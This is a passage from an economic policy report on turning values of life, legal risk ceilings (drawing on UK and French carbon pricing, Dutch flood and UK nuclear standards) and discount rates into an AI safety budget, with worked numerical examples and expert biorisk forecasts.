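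Free-riding can produce the same small budget. Britain has less than 1% of the world's population, so over 99% of the people its programme protects live elsewhere. Ministers may also expect the United States to pay for most of the same research if Britain doesn't. If they think nine-tenths of the 0.01-point reduction would happen anyway, the British money buys only 0.001 points. The implied value then rises from £14,700 to £147,000, even though nobody cares more than before.

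Even if the government fully believed the 0.01-point figure and ignored other countries, the £14,700 would be only a minimum. The government accepted the programme at that price, but it may have had no larger programme to reject, so its decision doesn't show the most it would have paid. A new institute can also struggle to hire enough qualified researchers, so a second £100 million might have bought much less safety than the first.

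The EPA's asbestos decisions were informative because the agency recorded the expected deaths and the cost for both the products it banned and the ones it left alone. A government could record the same figures for AI safety programmes. Suppose ministers approve a £100 million programme that they expect to lower the risk by 0.0001 percentage points, and reject a £300 million extension that they expect to lower it by another 0.0001 percentage points. Each would prevent 68 expected deaths, so the decisions would imply that ministers value preventing a death at between about £1.5 million and £4.4 million.

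## How can a legal target be turned into a price?

A legislature could also vote on how much AI risk it will accept, and leave officials to work out the cost of the last unit of risk reduction needed to stay within that limit. Economists call this cost a shadow price, and officials can use it where no market price exists. No government has done this for AI, but Britain has valued greenhouse gas emissions this way since 2009.

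### Two ways to price a tonne of carbon

One way to value a tonne of carbon dioxide is to estimate the harm it will do. Analysts model how an extra tonne will change the climate, add up the damage to crops, property and health over many decades, and convert the total into today's money. The result is the social cost of carbon.

The other way is to take a legal target as given and look for the cheapest way to meet it. Suppose a country must cut its emissions by 100 tonnes, and the cheapest plan is this:

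| Measure | Tonnes cut | Cost per tonne |
|---|---|---|
| Insulating houses | 60 | £20 |
| Replacing gas boilers | 30 | £80 |
| Cleaner steel | 10 | £250 |

The shadow price is £250, the cost of the last tonne, even though the average tonne costs only £61. Every ministry can use this price. If the transport ministry can cut a tonne for £200, it should, because the country can then cut one tonne less from steel, for a net saving of £50. If a new road would add a tonne, the country must cut another tonne from steel, so the road's appraisal should include a £250 cost.

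Under ideal conditions the two methods give the same price, because a well-informed legislature would stop cutting emissions when cutting another tonne cost more than the damage that tonne would do. But if a tonne does only £80 of damage, the steel measure costs £2,500 and prevents £800 of damage, so the target is too strict. Every ministry that uses the £250 price will then spend up to £250 to prevent £80 of damage.

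### The British and French prices

British officials once based their values for greenhouse gas emissions on damage estimates from the Stern Review, a report on the economics of climate change. The UK government (2009) replaced these with values derived from its emissions targets. It confirmed this approach in *Valuation of greenhouse gas emissions* (2021), partly because the approach relies less on uncertain damage estimates and partly because it fits the country's legal duty to reach net zero emissions by 2050.

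Officials calculated the 2021 values as follows, in 2020 prices:

1. They collected models of how the world could limit warming to 1.5°C, which the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) had compiled. The median carbon price in these models was £326 a tonne for 2040.
2. They assumed that the value rises by 1.5% a year. Working backwards from 2040 gives £264 for 2026, and working forwards gives £378 for 2050.
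3. They added a range of 50% either way, so the value for 2026 runs from £132 to £396.

The last tonne in this calculation is therefore the last one the world has to cut, not the last one Britain has to cut. The result also depends heavily on the choice of model. The government's own model gave £576 for 2040, which would have made the 2026 value about £468, well above the top of the official range. Officials preferred the IPCC's figure because many experts had reviewed it and it came from outside the government.

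The Regulatory Policy Committee's *Carbon valuation* (2025) puts the carbon value for 2025 at £273 in 2022 prices, which is the 2021 figure adjusted for inflation. It also reports that officials used these values to count £153 million of carbon savings as a benefit of one set of heating regulations, and £70 million of extra emissions as a cost of a discount on household energy bills.

Companies pay much less than the appraisal value for emissions permits. According to Argus Media, the government's models put the average permit price for 2026 at £22 to £47, which is less than a fifth of that value. The permit price reflects current conditions in the industries that need permits, while the appraisal value reflects the cost of meeting the target across the whole economy.

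France calls its equivalent the "value of climate action". The Haut-commissariat à la Stratégie et au Plan's *Avis du CS ESE sur la valeur de l'action pour le climat* (2025) gives it as €256 a tonne for 2025, €300 for 2030 and €563 for 2050, in 2023 prices. The value rises by 3.2% a year until 2060, the same as France's social discount rate, which is the yearly rate at which official analysis reduces the weight of future costs and benefits. OFCE (2025), a French economic research centre, explains that this makes a tonne cut later worth as much in today's money as a tonne cut now. Officials therefore can't make a project look better just by delaying it.

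The French value for 2025 had been €187. The government raised it by 37% after tightening its 2030 goal from a 40% cut in gross emissions to a 50% cut. No new evidence had shown that a tonne does 37% more damage. France Stratégie's *The new trajectory for the value of climate action* (2025) states that a more ambitious target means a higher value. France Stratégie's *La valeur de l'action pour le climat* (2019) had already raised the value for 2030 from €100 to €250, because targets and technology had changed and France had fallen behind on its cuts.

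### Should the target or the damage set the price?

The United States used damage estimates, and in 2021 economists disagreed about whether it should switch. In *The Social Cost of Carbon, Risk, Distribution, Market Failures*, Stern and Stiglitz (2021) argued that the standard damage models leave out the worst dangers. In one well-known model, 6°C of warming reduces GDP by only 10% to 12%, although that much warming might make large parts of the world uninhabitable. The optimal policy in that model lets temperatures rise by about 4°C.

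Stern and Stiglitz would rather choose the target by asking whether avoiding the extra harm of 4°C of warming is worth more than the cost of limiting warming to 2°C, which they estimate at 2% of GDP at most. If it is, governments should adopt the 2°C limit, and they don't need to know whether the harm is worth 5% of GDP or 50%. Stern and Stiglitz thought a carbon price of around $100 a ton by 2030 would be consistent with the world's climate goals, compared with about $60 under the Obama administration's damage estimates.

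Kaufman, Barron and colleagues (2020), in *A Near-Term to Net Zero Alternative to the Social Cost of Carbon*, also start from a target, but they estimate prices only for the next decade or so. They choose a year for reaching net zero and a path to it, calculate the price that would keep emissions on that path in the near term, and repeat this periodically. This avoids guessing what technology will cost in 2050. The price still depends heavily on the chosen year. In their summary, *Net Zero Carbon Prices* (2020), the price for 2025 is $32 a ton if the United States aims for net zero in 2060, $52 for 2050 and $93 for 2040.

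Aldy, Kotchen and colleagues (2021) objected in *Science* that a price derived from a target is only as sound as the target, which politicians choose. The first Trump administration had no target for net zero emissions, so under this method its carbon price would have been zero, however much damage a tonne of emissions did. Politicians can also affect the price through assumptions about later policy. When Britain was aiming for an 80% cut in emissions by 2050, its analysts assumed that the country would buy emissions reductions from abroad after 2030, which lowered the price substantially.

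Aldy and colleagues also objected that target-based prices can be even more uncertain than damage estimates, since models that limit warming to 1.5°C imply prices from $135 to $5,500 a tonne. They also pointed out that US agencies have to compare costs with benefits, and the cost of cutting the last tonne doesn't measure a benefit. A letter in Issues in Science and Technology's *Pricing Unknowable Risks* adds that officials who publish only the costs of climate policy may weaken public support for it.

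Stern, Stiglitz and colleagues replied in *A Social Cost of Carbon Consistent with a Net-Zero Climate Goal* (2022) that governments had already weighed benefits against costs when they chose the target, and had judged the risks of further warming unacceptable and the cost of avoiding them reasonable. If US law still requires a damage estimate, officials could at least check it against the target-based price. Kaufman doubts that damage estimates will ever be good enough. "The value of climate damages is not a thing we can estimate," he wrote in a comment quoted in the Breakthrough Journal's *Climate Economists Need to Get Their House in Order*.

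Politicians have interfered with damage estimates too, so the objection that they can change the price applies to both methods. The first Trump administration lowered the estimate for 2030 to $8 a ton by leaving out harm to other countries, and the Biden administration raised it to $62. Friedman reported that in May 2025 Jeffrey Clark, a White House official, told agencies that the government would no longer maintain a standard estimate.

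The objection that any error in the target carries over to the price is harder to answer. Stern and colleagues' reply works only if the people who chose the target knew roughly what it would cost and what it would prevent. Climate negotiators had several decades of scientific reports. A legislature that set a limit on AI risk in 2027 would have little more than surveys of experts.

### Legal limits on the risk of death

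Some safety laws already limit a probability. Much of the Netherlands lies below sea level, and since 2017 Dutch law has set standards for flood defences so that by 2050 nobody living behind a dike should face more than a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of dying in a flood. Engineers turn this into a standard for each stretch of dike:

chance of a flood × chance that a resident dies if it floods ≤ 1 in 100,000.

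Suppose a flood would kill 1 in 100 people in an area, after allowing for evacuation. The chance of a flood there must be at most 1 in 1,000 per year. If engineers find that the dike has a 1 in 300 chance of failing each year, the authorities have to strengthen it. The cost of the last improvement gives a shadow price for flood safety. The standard is stricter where a flood would kill many people at once or do a lot of economic damage.

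British nuclear regulators combine a limit with a cost test. They have treated a yearly risk of death of 1 in 10,000 as the most that a member of the public should have to tolerate from an industrial plant, and 1 in a million as low enough to need little further action. Between these two levels, the operator must keep reducing the risk unless the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. An operator whose plant has just met the limit must therefore still make cheap improvements.

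An AI catastrophe that killed everyone would expose each person to a risk of death equal to the probability of the catastrophe. These standards would then allow the following risks per decade:

| Standard | Yearly risk to one person | Risk per decade |
|---|---|---|
| British limit for industrial plants | 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% |
| Dutch flood standard | 1 in 100,000 | 0.01% |
| British level needing little further action | 1 in a million | 0.001% |

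The 1% risk in Jones's baseline is 10 times the British limit and 100 times the Dutch one. A limit on extinction risk should arguably be even stricter, because extinction would kill everyone.

### Proposed ceilings on AI risk

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies promised to define thresholds at which severe risks from their models would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. The thresholds that leading companies have published mostly describe capabilities, such as being able to help a novice make a biological weapon, and don't include a maximum probability of disaster. In 2024, the governance researchers Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung proposed that companies first decide how much risk is acceptable and use this to choose their capability thresholds. They still wanted companies to rely mainly on the capability thresholds for everyday decisions,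 because risk estimates are so unreliable.

According to *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, proposes a monthly ceiling on risk during AI development, along with minimum shares of computing power for customers and for safety research. A monthly ceiling allows more total risk the longer development takes. With a ceiling of 0.1% a month, the total risk could reach about 1.8% over 18 months.

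A developer might meet a monthly ceiling without making anyone safer. Gan distinguishes the danger of having a capable system in use, which grows with time, from the danger of creating a more capable one, which is the same however slowly the developer works. If creating a system carries a total risk of 1%, spreading the work over 10 months makes the risk about 0.1% a month. Taking 20 months instead lowers it to about 0.05% a month, which meets a stricter monthly ceiling, but the total is still 1%. The extra time would help only if researchers used it to make the system safer. A legislature that cares about the total risk should therefore limit the total, and use monthly ceilings only to help keep developers within that limit.

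Gan also estimates how much a given sacrifice would improve safety. In the model, a company divides its computing power between developing stronger AI, making it safer and serving customers. At full speed, the company takes 18 months to develop AI that outperforms top human experts. A regulator moves some computing power from serving customers to safety research, mostly early on. Customers lose 11.5% of the services they would have received during those 18 months, or about two months' worth.

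| Risk of catastrophe at full speed | Risk with more safety research | Points removed | Share of services lost per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 51% | 24 | 0.5% |
| 25% | 14% | 11 | 1.0% |

The price of a percentage point of safety is twice as high when the initial risk is 25% as when it is 75%. Gan says these numbers come from a scenario built on judgments about risk and are not estimates of the real probability of catastrophe. The model is still useful because it measures cost in services that customers would go without, which a company could estimate from its own sales. Even the lower remaining risk of 14% is 140 times the British limit for industrial plants, so a legislature that adopted that limit would need far more effective measures than this one.

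### From a ceiling to a budget

With a less alarming starting point, the calculation works much as it does for carbon. Suppose the United States faces a 1.0% risk per decade of an AI catastrophe that would kill all 340 million people in the country, and Congress sets a ceiling of 0.6%. Officials find three measures whose effects add up:

| Measure | Cost | Risk removed | Cost per point |
|---|---|---|---|
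| Outside testing of new models | $2 billion | 0.2 points | $10 billion |
| Monitoring of systems in use | $10 billion | 0.1 points | $100 billion |
| Secure data centres for the most capable models | $40 billion | 0.1 points | $400 billion |

The country needs all three measures to remove 0.4 points, so the AI safety budget is $52 billion for the decade. The shadow price is the cost per point of the most expensive measure it needs, $400 billion.

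Other ministries can use this price too. Suppose the energy ministry could remove 0.01 points of risk by spending $3 billion to secure the power grid against AI systems. It should do so, because the government could then spend $4 billion less on secure data centres and still meet the ceiling, assuming it can scale them back slightly. Without a common price, the energy ministry might reject the measure because $3 billion seems like a lot for such a small reduction.

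The cost of the last measure can also show whether the ceiling is reasonable. The data centres would prevent 340,000 expected deaths (0.1% of 340 million) at about $118,000 each, far below the $10 million that US agencies would normally pay. Suppose a fourth measure would remove another 0.05 points for $300 billion. It would prevent 170,000 expected deaths at about $1.8 million each, which is still well below $10 million, but the ceiling doesn't require it. Congress has therefore set a laxer limit than the government's own value of a life would justify. A rule like the British one for nuclear plants would solve this problem by requiring the government to keep reducing the risk below 0.6% until the cost was grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

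The price is also very sensitive to where Congress sets the ceiling:

| Ceiling per decade | Budget | Shadow price per point | Cost per death prevented by the last measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | $2 billion | $10 billion | $2,900 |
| 0.7% | $12 billion | $100 billion | $29,000 |
| 0.6% | $52 billion | $400 billion | $118,000 |
| 0.55% | $352 billion | $6 trillion | $1.8 million |

Lowering the ceiling from 0.8% to 0.6% multiplies the shadow price by 40, even though nobody has learned anything about AI or what people want. If Congress chose 0.6% as a compromise between two parties, the $400 billion is only the cost of obeying the law. The price would be much better evidence of society's willingness to pay if members had seen the table before they voted. They would then have accepted the $40 billion measure and rejected the $300 billion one, which implies that they value preventing a death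 at between $118,000 and $1.8 million.

If members chose the ceiling partly to protect later generations, that range already includes some altruistic willingness to pay, so a ministry shouldn't add it again.

### What is missing for AI

Officials can price carbon because they can measure emissions in a common unit. They convert methane and other greenhouse gases into the equivalent amount of carbon dioxide, so they can compare a farm's emissions with a power station's. AI safety has no agreed unit. One team of experts might think that outside testing lowers the risk of catastrophe by 0.2 points while another thinks the reduction is 0.002 points, and no instrument can show which is right. If the second team is right, the $2 billion measure in the example costs $1 trillion per point instead of $10 billion, and should rank last instead of first.

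The same problem makes it impossible to draw a reliable cost curve for AI. Engineers know roughly what a heat pump costs and how much gas it saves. The costs of AI safety measures are fairly easy to estimate, but the reductions in risk aren't. The measures would probably also overlap, like the two defences against engineered pathogens.

This makes the target-based method less helpful for AI than for carbon. A carbon target lets officials skip the most uncertain step, estimating the damage a tonne does. For AI, the value of a statistical life already gives them a rough figure for the damage, and the most uncertain step is estimating how far each measure lowers the risk. Officials still have to make that estimate even with a ceiling.

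AI laws also contain no numerical target comparable to the one Britain has proposed for emissions. In June 2026 the British government published draft legislation to cut emissions to 87% below their 1990 level by 2040, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (Evans, 2026). A legislature could adopt a target for AI risk at any time, but without an agreed way to measure that risk, a developer could claim to meet a risk ceiling of 0.6% and a regulator would struggle to prove otherwise.

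A more practical approach might be to limit something regulators can measure. British law limits emissions rather than the planet's temperature, because the government can count emissions and change them. Similarly, a law could require that outside testers succeed in no more than 1 in 1,000 attempts to make a model evade its safeguards. If developers already achieve 1 in 100, they could estimate the cost of reaching 1 in 1,000, which would give the ministry a shadow price for resistance to attack. Britain reviews its carbon values every five years, but this price would need more frequent updates because new AI models could make the tests and cost estimates obsolete within months.

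The ministry would still have to judge how much a more resistant model lowers the risk of catastrophe before it could compare this price with the value of a life. Climate scientists can estimate how much warming an extra billion tonnes of carbon dioxide will cause, but nobody can yet estimate how much the risk of catastrophe falls when testers succeed once in 1,000 attempts instead of once in 100.

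## How much does harm in the distant future count in a budget today?

Most of the calculations so far have concerned deaths within about ten years. AI could also do harm that builds up slowly or never ends, such as permanent disempowerment. How much of that harm counts in a budget depends on the social discount rate. For a rate r and a benefit that arrives in t years,

present value = future benefit ÷ (1 + r)ᵗ.

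The choice of rate makes a moderate difference over a decade and an enormous one over a century:

| Discount rate | $10 million in 10 years | $10 million in 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | $5.1 million | $11,500 |
| 3% | $7.4 million | $520,000 |
| 2% | $8.2 million | $1.4 million |
| 1% | $9.1 million | $3.7 million |

At an annual discount rate of 7%, a ministry should refuse to spend even $12,000 today to secure $10 million of benefits in 2126, but at 1% it should be willing to spend $3.6 million.

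### The Ramsey formula

Britain derives its rate from a formula named after the mathematician Frank Ramsey. It is a version of the one that linked interest rates to fear of extinction:

r = ρ + γg + L.

Until October 2026 the Treasury set ρ at 0.5%, γ at 1, g at 2% and L at 1%, which gives 3.5%.

The first term, ρ, is impatience, which makes a benefit count for less merely because it comes later. At 0.5% a year, a benefit to a person living in 2126 counts about 61% as much as the same benefit to an equally rich person today.

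The second term, γg, reflects that extra money is worth less as consumption grows. If γ is 1, an extra pound is worth half as much to someone who is twice as rich.

This reasoning applies better to money than to lives, because richer people will also pay more to stay alive. British officials therefore used to leave γg out when they discounted health, which gave a rate of 1.5%. *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026), an independent report for the Treasury, recommends that officials instead express health in money, increase its value with incomes by perhaps 2% a year, and then apply the ordinary rate. This gives much the same answer, but leaving out the increase would greatly undervalue future lives. At a constant 3% discount rate, preventing a death in 100 years is worth about £104,000 today if its value stays at £2 million, but about £750,000 if that value rises by 2%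 a year.

The last term, L, was an allowance for catastrophe. It combined the risks of human extinction, individual death and a project becoming obsolete, in unspecified proportions. If a disaster might destroy a bridge or its users, the bridge's later benefits are less certain and should count for less.

Using this discount rate to value an AI safety programme is circular, because the rate depends partly on the danger the programme is meant to reduce. Suppose the danger from AI accounts for half of the 1% in the discount rate. A programme that removed this danger would cut the rate from 3.5% to 3%, and the present value of a £10 million benefit in 100 years from any other project would rise from about £320,000 to £520,000. Officials who discount the programme at 3.5% miss this gain because they assume the danger remains.

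### Britain's new rate

Freeman and Groom propose lowering g to 1.5%, because growth has slowed, and raising γ to 1.25. They also subtract 0.5% for rare economic disasters, since people who fear a deep slump have more reason to save:

0.5% + 1.25 × 1.5% − 0.5% = 1.875%.

After comparing this with bond yields, a survey and other countries' rules, they settle on a discount rate of 2% for benefits that carry no risk. They then add 1 percentage point for ordinary projects, whose benefits tend to be largest when the country is doing well and needs them least. A new railway, for example, carries more passengers in a boom.

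Other projects bring most of their benefits when society is in trouble. Freeman and Groom call these "social insurance" and give pandemic preparedness and counter-terrorism as examples. They would subtract 0.5% for such projects instead of adding 1%, making the rate 1.5%. An emergency system for shutting down dangerous AI seems to qualify, although under their proposal a ministry would have to persuade the Treasury that it did.

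All these rates fall over time:

| | Years 0–30 | Years 31–75 | Years 76–125 | Value today of £10 million in 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old British rates | 3.5% | 3.0% | 2.5% | £510,000 |
| Proposed, ordinary projects | 3.0% | 2.5% | 2.25% | £780,000 |
| Proposed, social insurance | 1.5% | 1.0% | 0.75% | £3.4 million |

The rates fall because nobody knows how fast the economy will grow. Suppose the right rate is either 1% or 5%, with equal probability. Then £10 million in 100 years is worth either £3.7 million or £76,000 today, and the average, £1.9 million, corresponds to a single rate of about 1.7%. For a benefit in 10 years, the same uncertainty corresponds to a rate of about 2.8%. The lower rate matters more over long periods because the value calculated at the higher rate becomes too small to add much to the average.

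On 28 October 2026, HM Treasury updated the manual that departments must follow when they propose significant spending. The headline discount rate is now 3%. Ministers accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and another five in part, according to the University of York (2026), where Freeman works.

Even a well-chosen discount rate may be the wrong tool for an AI catastrophe. The formula works for projects that leave the rest of the economy much as it was. For the largest and longest-lasting projects, Freeman and Groom want officials to analyse people's welfare directly instead of using a standard rate. Under the old rules, from 2018, HM Treasury limited calculations to 125 years, so appraisals left out anything that happened later.

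### What markets can and can't tell us

Analysts could also take the discount rate from markets, but few financial contracts run for very long. In June 2026, inflation-protected British government bonds yielded 1.7% a year over 10 years, 2.2% over 30 and 2.0% over 40, the longest term in the Bank of England figures that Freeman and Groom use. These yields could help a ministry value harm to a child born in 2030, but would help little with harm to her grandchildren. They also reflect temporary conditions. For years, the central bank's bond purchases helped push them well below the Treasury's rate.

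The closest thing to a market price for the distant future comes from housing. *Very Long-Run Discount Rates* (Giglio, Maggiori and Stroebel, 2015) studies homes in the UK and Singapore, where a buyer can own a home permanently or buy a lease of 99 to 999 years. The difference in price between a permanently owned home and an otherwise identical leased one is what buyers pay today to own the home after the lease ends.

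1. Suppose permanent ownership of a house costs £300,000, and a 100-year lease on an identical one costs £255,000.
2. Buyers then pay £45,000, or 15% of the price, for the use of the house from 2126 onwards.
3. If rents rise by 0.7% a year, this implies a discount rate of about 2.6%.
4. At a rate of 7%, buyers would pay only about £700 for those later years.

Giglio, Maggiori and Stroebel found that 100-year leases sold for over 10% less than permanent ownership, and concluded that buyers discount benefits a century away at less than 2.6% a year. This is strong evidence against using 7% for such benefits. The nuisance of dealing with a landlord may explain some of the price difference, but it would have to explain nearly all of it for 7% to be plausible.

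We can learn much less from the leases about catastrophe. Like the owner of the half-grown oaks, a buyer doesn't need to care about 2126, because she can sell to someone who will sell to someone else. House prices, like other asset prices, reflect only the futures in which people survive. Finally, rents tend to be high when the country is prosperous, whereas safety measures are most valuable in a disaster. Investors usually demand a higher return from assets like houses than from insurance, so 2.6% is probably too high a rate for AI safety.

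### A rate that changes with the government

Markets don't determine the discount rate, so governments choose it. An elected government's rate is a standing rule about how much people in the future count, which makes it a democratic commitment, though an unusually technical one.

The American rule has changed twice in a short time. Under guidance from 2003, agencies had to use discount rates of both 3% and 7%, and could also test a lower rate for effects on later generations. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) replaced these with 2% in November 2023. According to the law firm Bergeson & Campbell, the new rate was 2.0% for effects up to 2079, then fell gradually to as little as 1.1%. OMB (2023) planned to update the estimates every three years, starting in 2026.

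The new guidance applied to proposed rules from 1 March 2024, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, but OMB withdrew it early in 2025 after President Trump ordered a return to the 2003 version. Critics cited by the Environmental Data and Governance Initiative objected that the Regulatory Right-to-Know Act sets requirements for such guidance. In *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*, Cordes (2026), one of eight experts who had reviewed the 2023 draft, still supported a revision, with some caveats.

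American regulators are therefore back to discount rates of 3% and 7%. The lower rates that OMB (2026) published in March are for decisions such as whether to lease or buy a building, and OMB states that they don't apply to regulations or to cost-benefit analysis of public investment.

A $10 million benefit a century away was thus worth at least $1.4 million to a regulator in 2024. A year later, it was worth either $520,000 or $11,500, depending on the discount rate. Americans surely didn't lose most of their concern for their great-grandchildren in that year. Few voters can have had a view on the discount rate, though a president may have won votes by promising less regulation.

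Britain's 3.5% discount rate lasted from 2003 to 2026, through several changes of governing party, but probably because of neglect. Nobody updated the growth estimate behind it, which came from 1949 to 1999. The rate's survival is therefore weaker evidence of what voters accept than a policy's survival would normally be. The government also had reasons for cutting the rate beyond concern for later generations. Parashuraman reported for Reuters that the cut was part of a plan to boost investment and give transport and housing projects a "fairer hearing".

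The official rate is still useful for consistency. If the government discounts flood defences at 3%, a ministry that discounts AI safety at 7% needs to explain why it gives the same future death less weight. A ministry could also publish each year's undiscounted benefits, as Freeman and Groom recommend for projects that affect later generations. Anyone could then apply a different rate, so the analysis would remain usable if a new government changed the official one.

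### Should the market or ethics set the rate?

Supporters of market-based rates start from opportunity cost, which is what the money could earn elsewhere. Suppose a measure costs $100,000 today and prevents $10 million of damage in 100 years. If the government could instead invest the $100,000 at 7% a year after inflation, it would grow to about $87 million by then. Later generations could repair the damage and have about $77 million left, so the measure would be a poor way to help them.

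Britain took this approach until 2003. The Treasury wanted to stop nationalised industries from investing in projects that earned much less than private companies did. That worry is reasonable, because a government that uses too low a discount rate can waste money that would have made people in the future richer.

The argument is weaker for catastrophes. Somebody would have to leave the fund untouched for a century. The 7% is also a return on risky investments, and at a safe 2% the $100,000 would grow to only about $720,000. Most importantly, money can't compensate people who died in a catastrophe, and it may not help people who have permanently lost control of their society.

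The alternative is to choose the rate on ethical grounds, by asking how much weight a good government would give to later people. CETEx's *Response to the UK Government review of discounting in the Green Book* recommends keeping this approach. Some supporters of the approach would set ρ at zero, because a person's date of birth seems no better a reason than her place of birth to ignore her suffering.

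Setting ρ is an ethical choice, and someone has to make it. A ministry that sets ρ at zero because philosophers recommend it is acting as a trustee for the unborn, in Pigou's sense, and may spend more on them than its citizens would. Freeman and Groom found little good evidence on what the public thinks ρ should be, and kept it at 0.5% partly on expert advice.

The two approaches currently give similar rates for safe benefits, 1.875% from the formula and slightly over 2% from the bond market. They disagree more about risk. Freeman and Groom estimate that the extra return for an average public project should be about 1.9% based on markets but only 0.5% based on welfare, and they recommend 1% as a compromise. A safety programme that works like insurance should arguably have a negative extra return under either approach, which counts against using a 7% rate.

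### Early deaths and permanent harm

The choice of discount rate makes little difference for a catastrophe in 2036. Raising the rate from 1% to 7% reduces the present value of preventing a death by less than half, while expert estimates of the probability of catastrophe differ by a factor of ten or more.

Permanent harm is different. Suppose AI disempowers humanity but kills nobody, and each person from then on loses freedoms worth $1,000 a year. With a constant population, the total loss per person alive today is $1,000 ÷ r:

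| Discount rate | Present value of the loss | Share that falls after the first 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | $14,300 | 0.1% |
| 3% | $33,300 | 5% |
| 2% | $50,000 | 14% |
| 1% | $100,000 | 37% |

At a 7% discount rate, a loss that lasts forever is hardly worse than one that lasts for a century. A ministry using this rate would put almost all its effort into preventing early deaths and give little extra weight to the possibility that disempowerment is irreversible.

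### People who may never exist

The people in this table will exist whatever happens with AI. Extinction would prevent later generations from existing, and how much weight to give them is a separate question from what discount rate to use. Someone who thinks never existing harms nobody could give them no weight even at a discount rate of zero. Someone else could give them full weight but discount at 7%, which would leave little of their value after a century.

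Jones keeps the two choices apart. His model discounts later years by about 1% a year, and represents future generations by a separate term:

value at stake = V + N × F.

Here V is the value of the remaining life of a person alive today, F is the value of a whole life that has yet to begin, and N is the number of future people counted, as a multiple of the present population. Setting N to 1 instead of zero raises the baseline from 15.8% to 29.5% of GDP a year. In Jones's simulations, it raises the average from 8.1% to 18.4%, and the share of runs in which spending nothing is best falls from 33.1% to 15.0%.

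Jones assumes that a newborn's life is worth twice an average adult's remaining life. An average American is about 40 and has about 40 years left, while a newborn has about 80, so the value doubles from $10 million to $20 million. This treats every year of life as equally valuable, however far off it is. At Jones's own 1% discount rate, the second 40 years are worth about two-thirds as much as the first 40, so a newborn's life would be worth about $16.7 million. Jones still considers the doubling cautious because future people may be richer and live longer.

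He describes the result as equivalent to tripling V, but the 29.5% seems to come from comparing a newborn's $20 million with $7.5 million for an adult who is ten years older when the danger arrives, which multiplies the value at stake by about 3.7. An exact tripling would give about 27%.

The weight on future people matters even more once the model's units are corrected. At a 1% risk, the recommended spending under the corrected model is zero if only living people count. Adding one future generation raises it to about 5% of GDP a year, or just under 3% with an exact tripling. For someone who accepts a 1% risk and Jones's other assumptions, the case for spending anything therefore depends entirely on counting future people who may never exist.

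The model doesn't determine N, and the same value can reflect different moral views. One person might set N to 1 because she cares about her children's generation but none after it. Another might care about every later generation but give each one half the weight of the one before, so that the weights add up to 1 (½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 1). If generations are 30 years apart, this is equivalent to discounting by about 2.3% a year. Applying an official discount rate on top of these weights would count the same impatience twice.

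A ministry that relies on altruistic willingness to pay doesn't have to choose N. If citizens would pay $5 a year now for refuges that might save people in 2150, the $5 already reflects how much they care about what happens then and about people who may never be born. The ministry should count this year's $5 in full, whatever the official discount rate is.

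## How would a government turn these values into an AI safety budget?

A ministry that has chosen a value of life, a discount rate and an allowance for later generations can set an AI safety budget in much the same way as a budget for safer roads:

1. List the possible measures, including regulations as well as spending programmes.
2. Estimate how much risk each one would remove if the cheaper measures were already in place.
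3. Put a money value on each reduction.
4. Fund every measure that is worth more than it costs.
5. Review the list as costs and evidence change.

### A worked case

Suppose a country of 70 million people values preventing a death at £2 million. Its officials are considering three measures for the next decade: outside testing of new models for £1 billion, research on controlling AI systems for £5 billion, and secure data centres for £30 billion. They expect each to take 0.02 percentage points off the probability of an AI catastrophe that kills everyone in the country.

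Each measure would then prevent 70 million × 0.0002 = 14,000 expected deaths, worth 14,000 × £2 million = £28 billion. Testing and research each cost less than that and the data centres cost more, so the government would fund only testing and research, for a budget of £6 billion.

If the country has also made a commitment to future generations that doubles the value of each reduction, all three measures pass. But officials may also have overestimated what the measures achieve. The table shows what happens if each one removes only a tenth as much risk:

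| Future generations | Effectiveness | Value of each measure | Measures that pass | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not counted | As expected | £28 billion | Testing, research | £6 billion |
| Double the value | As expected | £56 billion | All three | £36 billion |
| Not counted | Ten times lower | £2.8 billion | Testing | £1 billion |
| Double the value | Ten times lower | £5.6 billion | Testing, research | £6 billion |

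Effectiveness matters as much as willingness to pay here. The same £6 billion could come from a government that ignores later generations and trusts its measures, or from one that cares about them and has doubts. (In the last row, research passes so narrowly that discounting the benefit at 3% for ten years would make it fail.)

Officials should test each measure separately. Without the commitment to future generations, the three measures together are worth £84 billion and cost £36 billion, so the package passes even though the data centres cost £2 billion more than they are worth. Shulman and Thornley apply their main test to a whole package. That package includes a wastewater monitoring network that would cost $18.4 billion to build and $10.4 billion a year to run, or about $122 billion over the decade. A ministry would want to know what the network adds before paying for it.

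If officials can't estimate how much risk a measure removes, they can calculate how much it would have to remove to justify its cost. At £28 billion per 0.02 points, testing is worth its cost if it removes at least 0.0007 points, research if it removes 0.0036 and the data centres if they remove 0.021. Experts can probably judge whether testing exceeds such a low threshold more easily than they can agree on exactly how much risk it removes.

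More effective measures can justify a smaller budget. In Jones's model, the best amount to spend falls from 15.8% to 12.5% of GDP if spending a year's GDP would remove 80% of the removable risk instead of half. (With the units corrected, both spending figures apply to a 10% risk.) In the worked case, the ministry could stop at £1 billion if testing alone removed all 0.06 points.

### How well do the measures work?

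Some of the most detailed evidence concerns engineered epidemics, and it consists of forecasts. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, asked 46 experts and 22 people with strong forecasting records about the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* gives the median expert's answers:

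| Situation in 2028 | Yearly risk |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make live influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

Under the safeguards, developers would keep their leading models' weights private and protect the models against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's restrictions. Major economies would require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders. Together these measures would remove 0.85 points of risk a year, or almost 90% of what AI had added.

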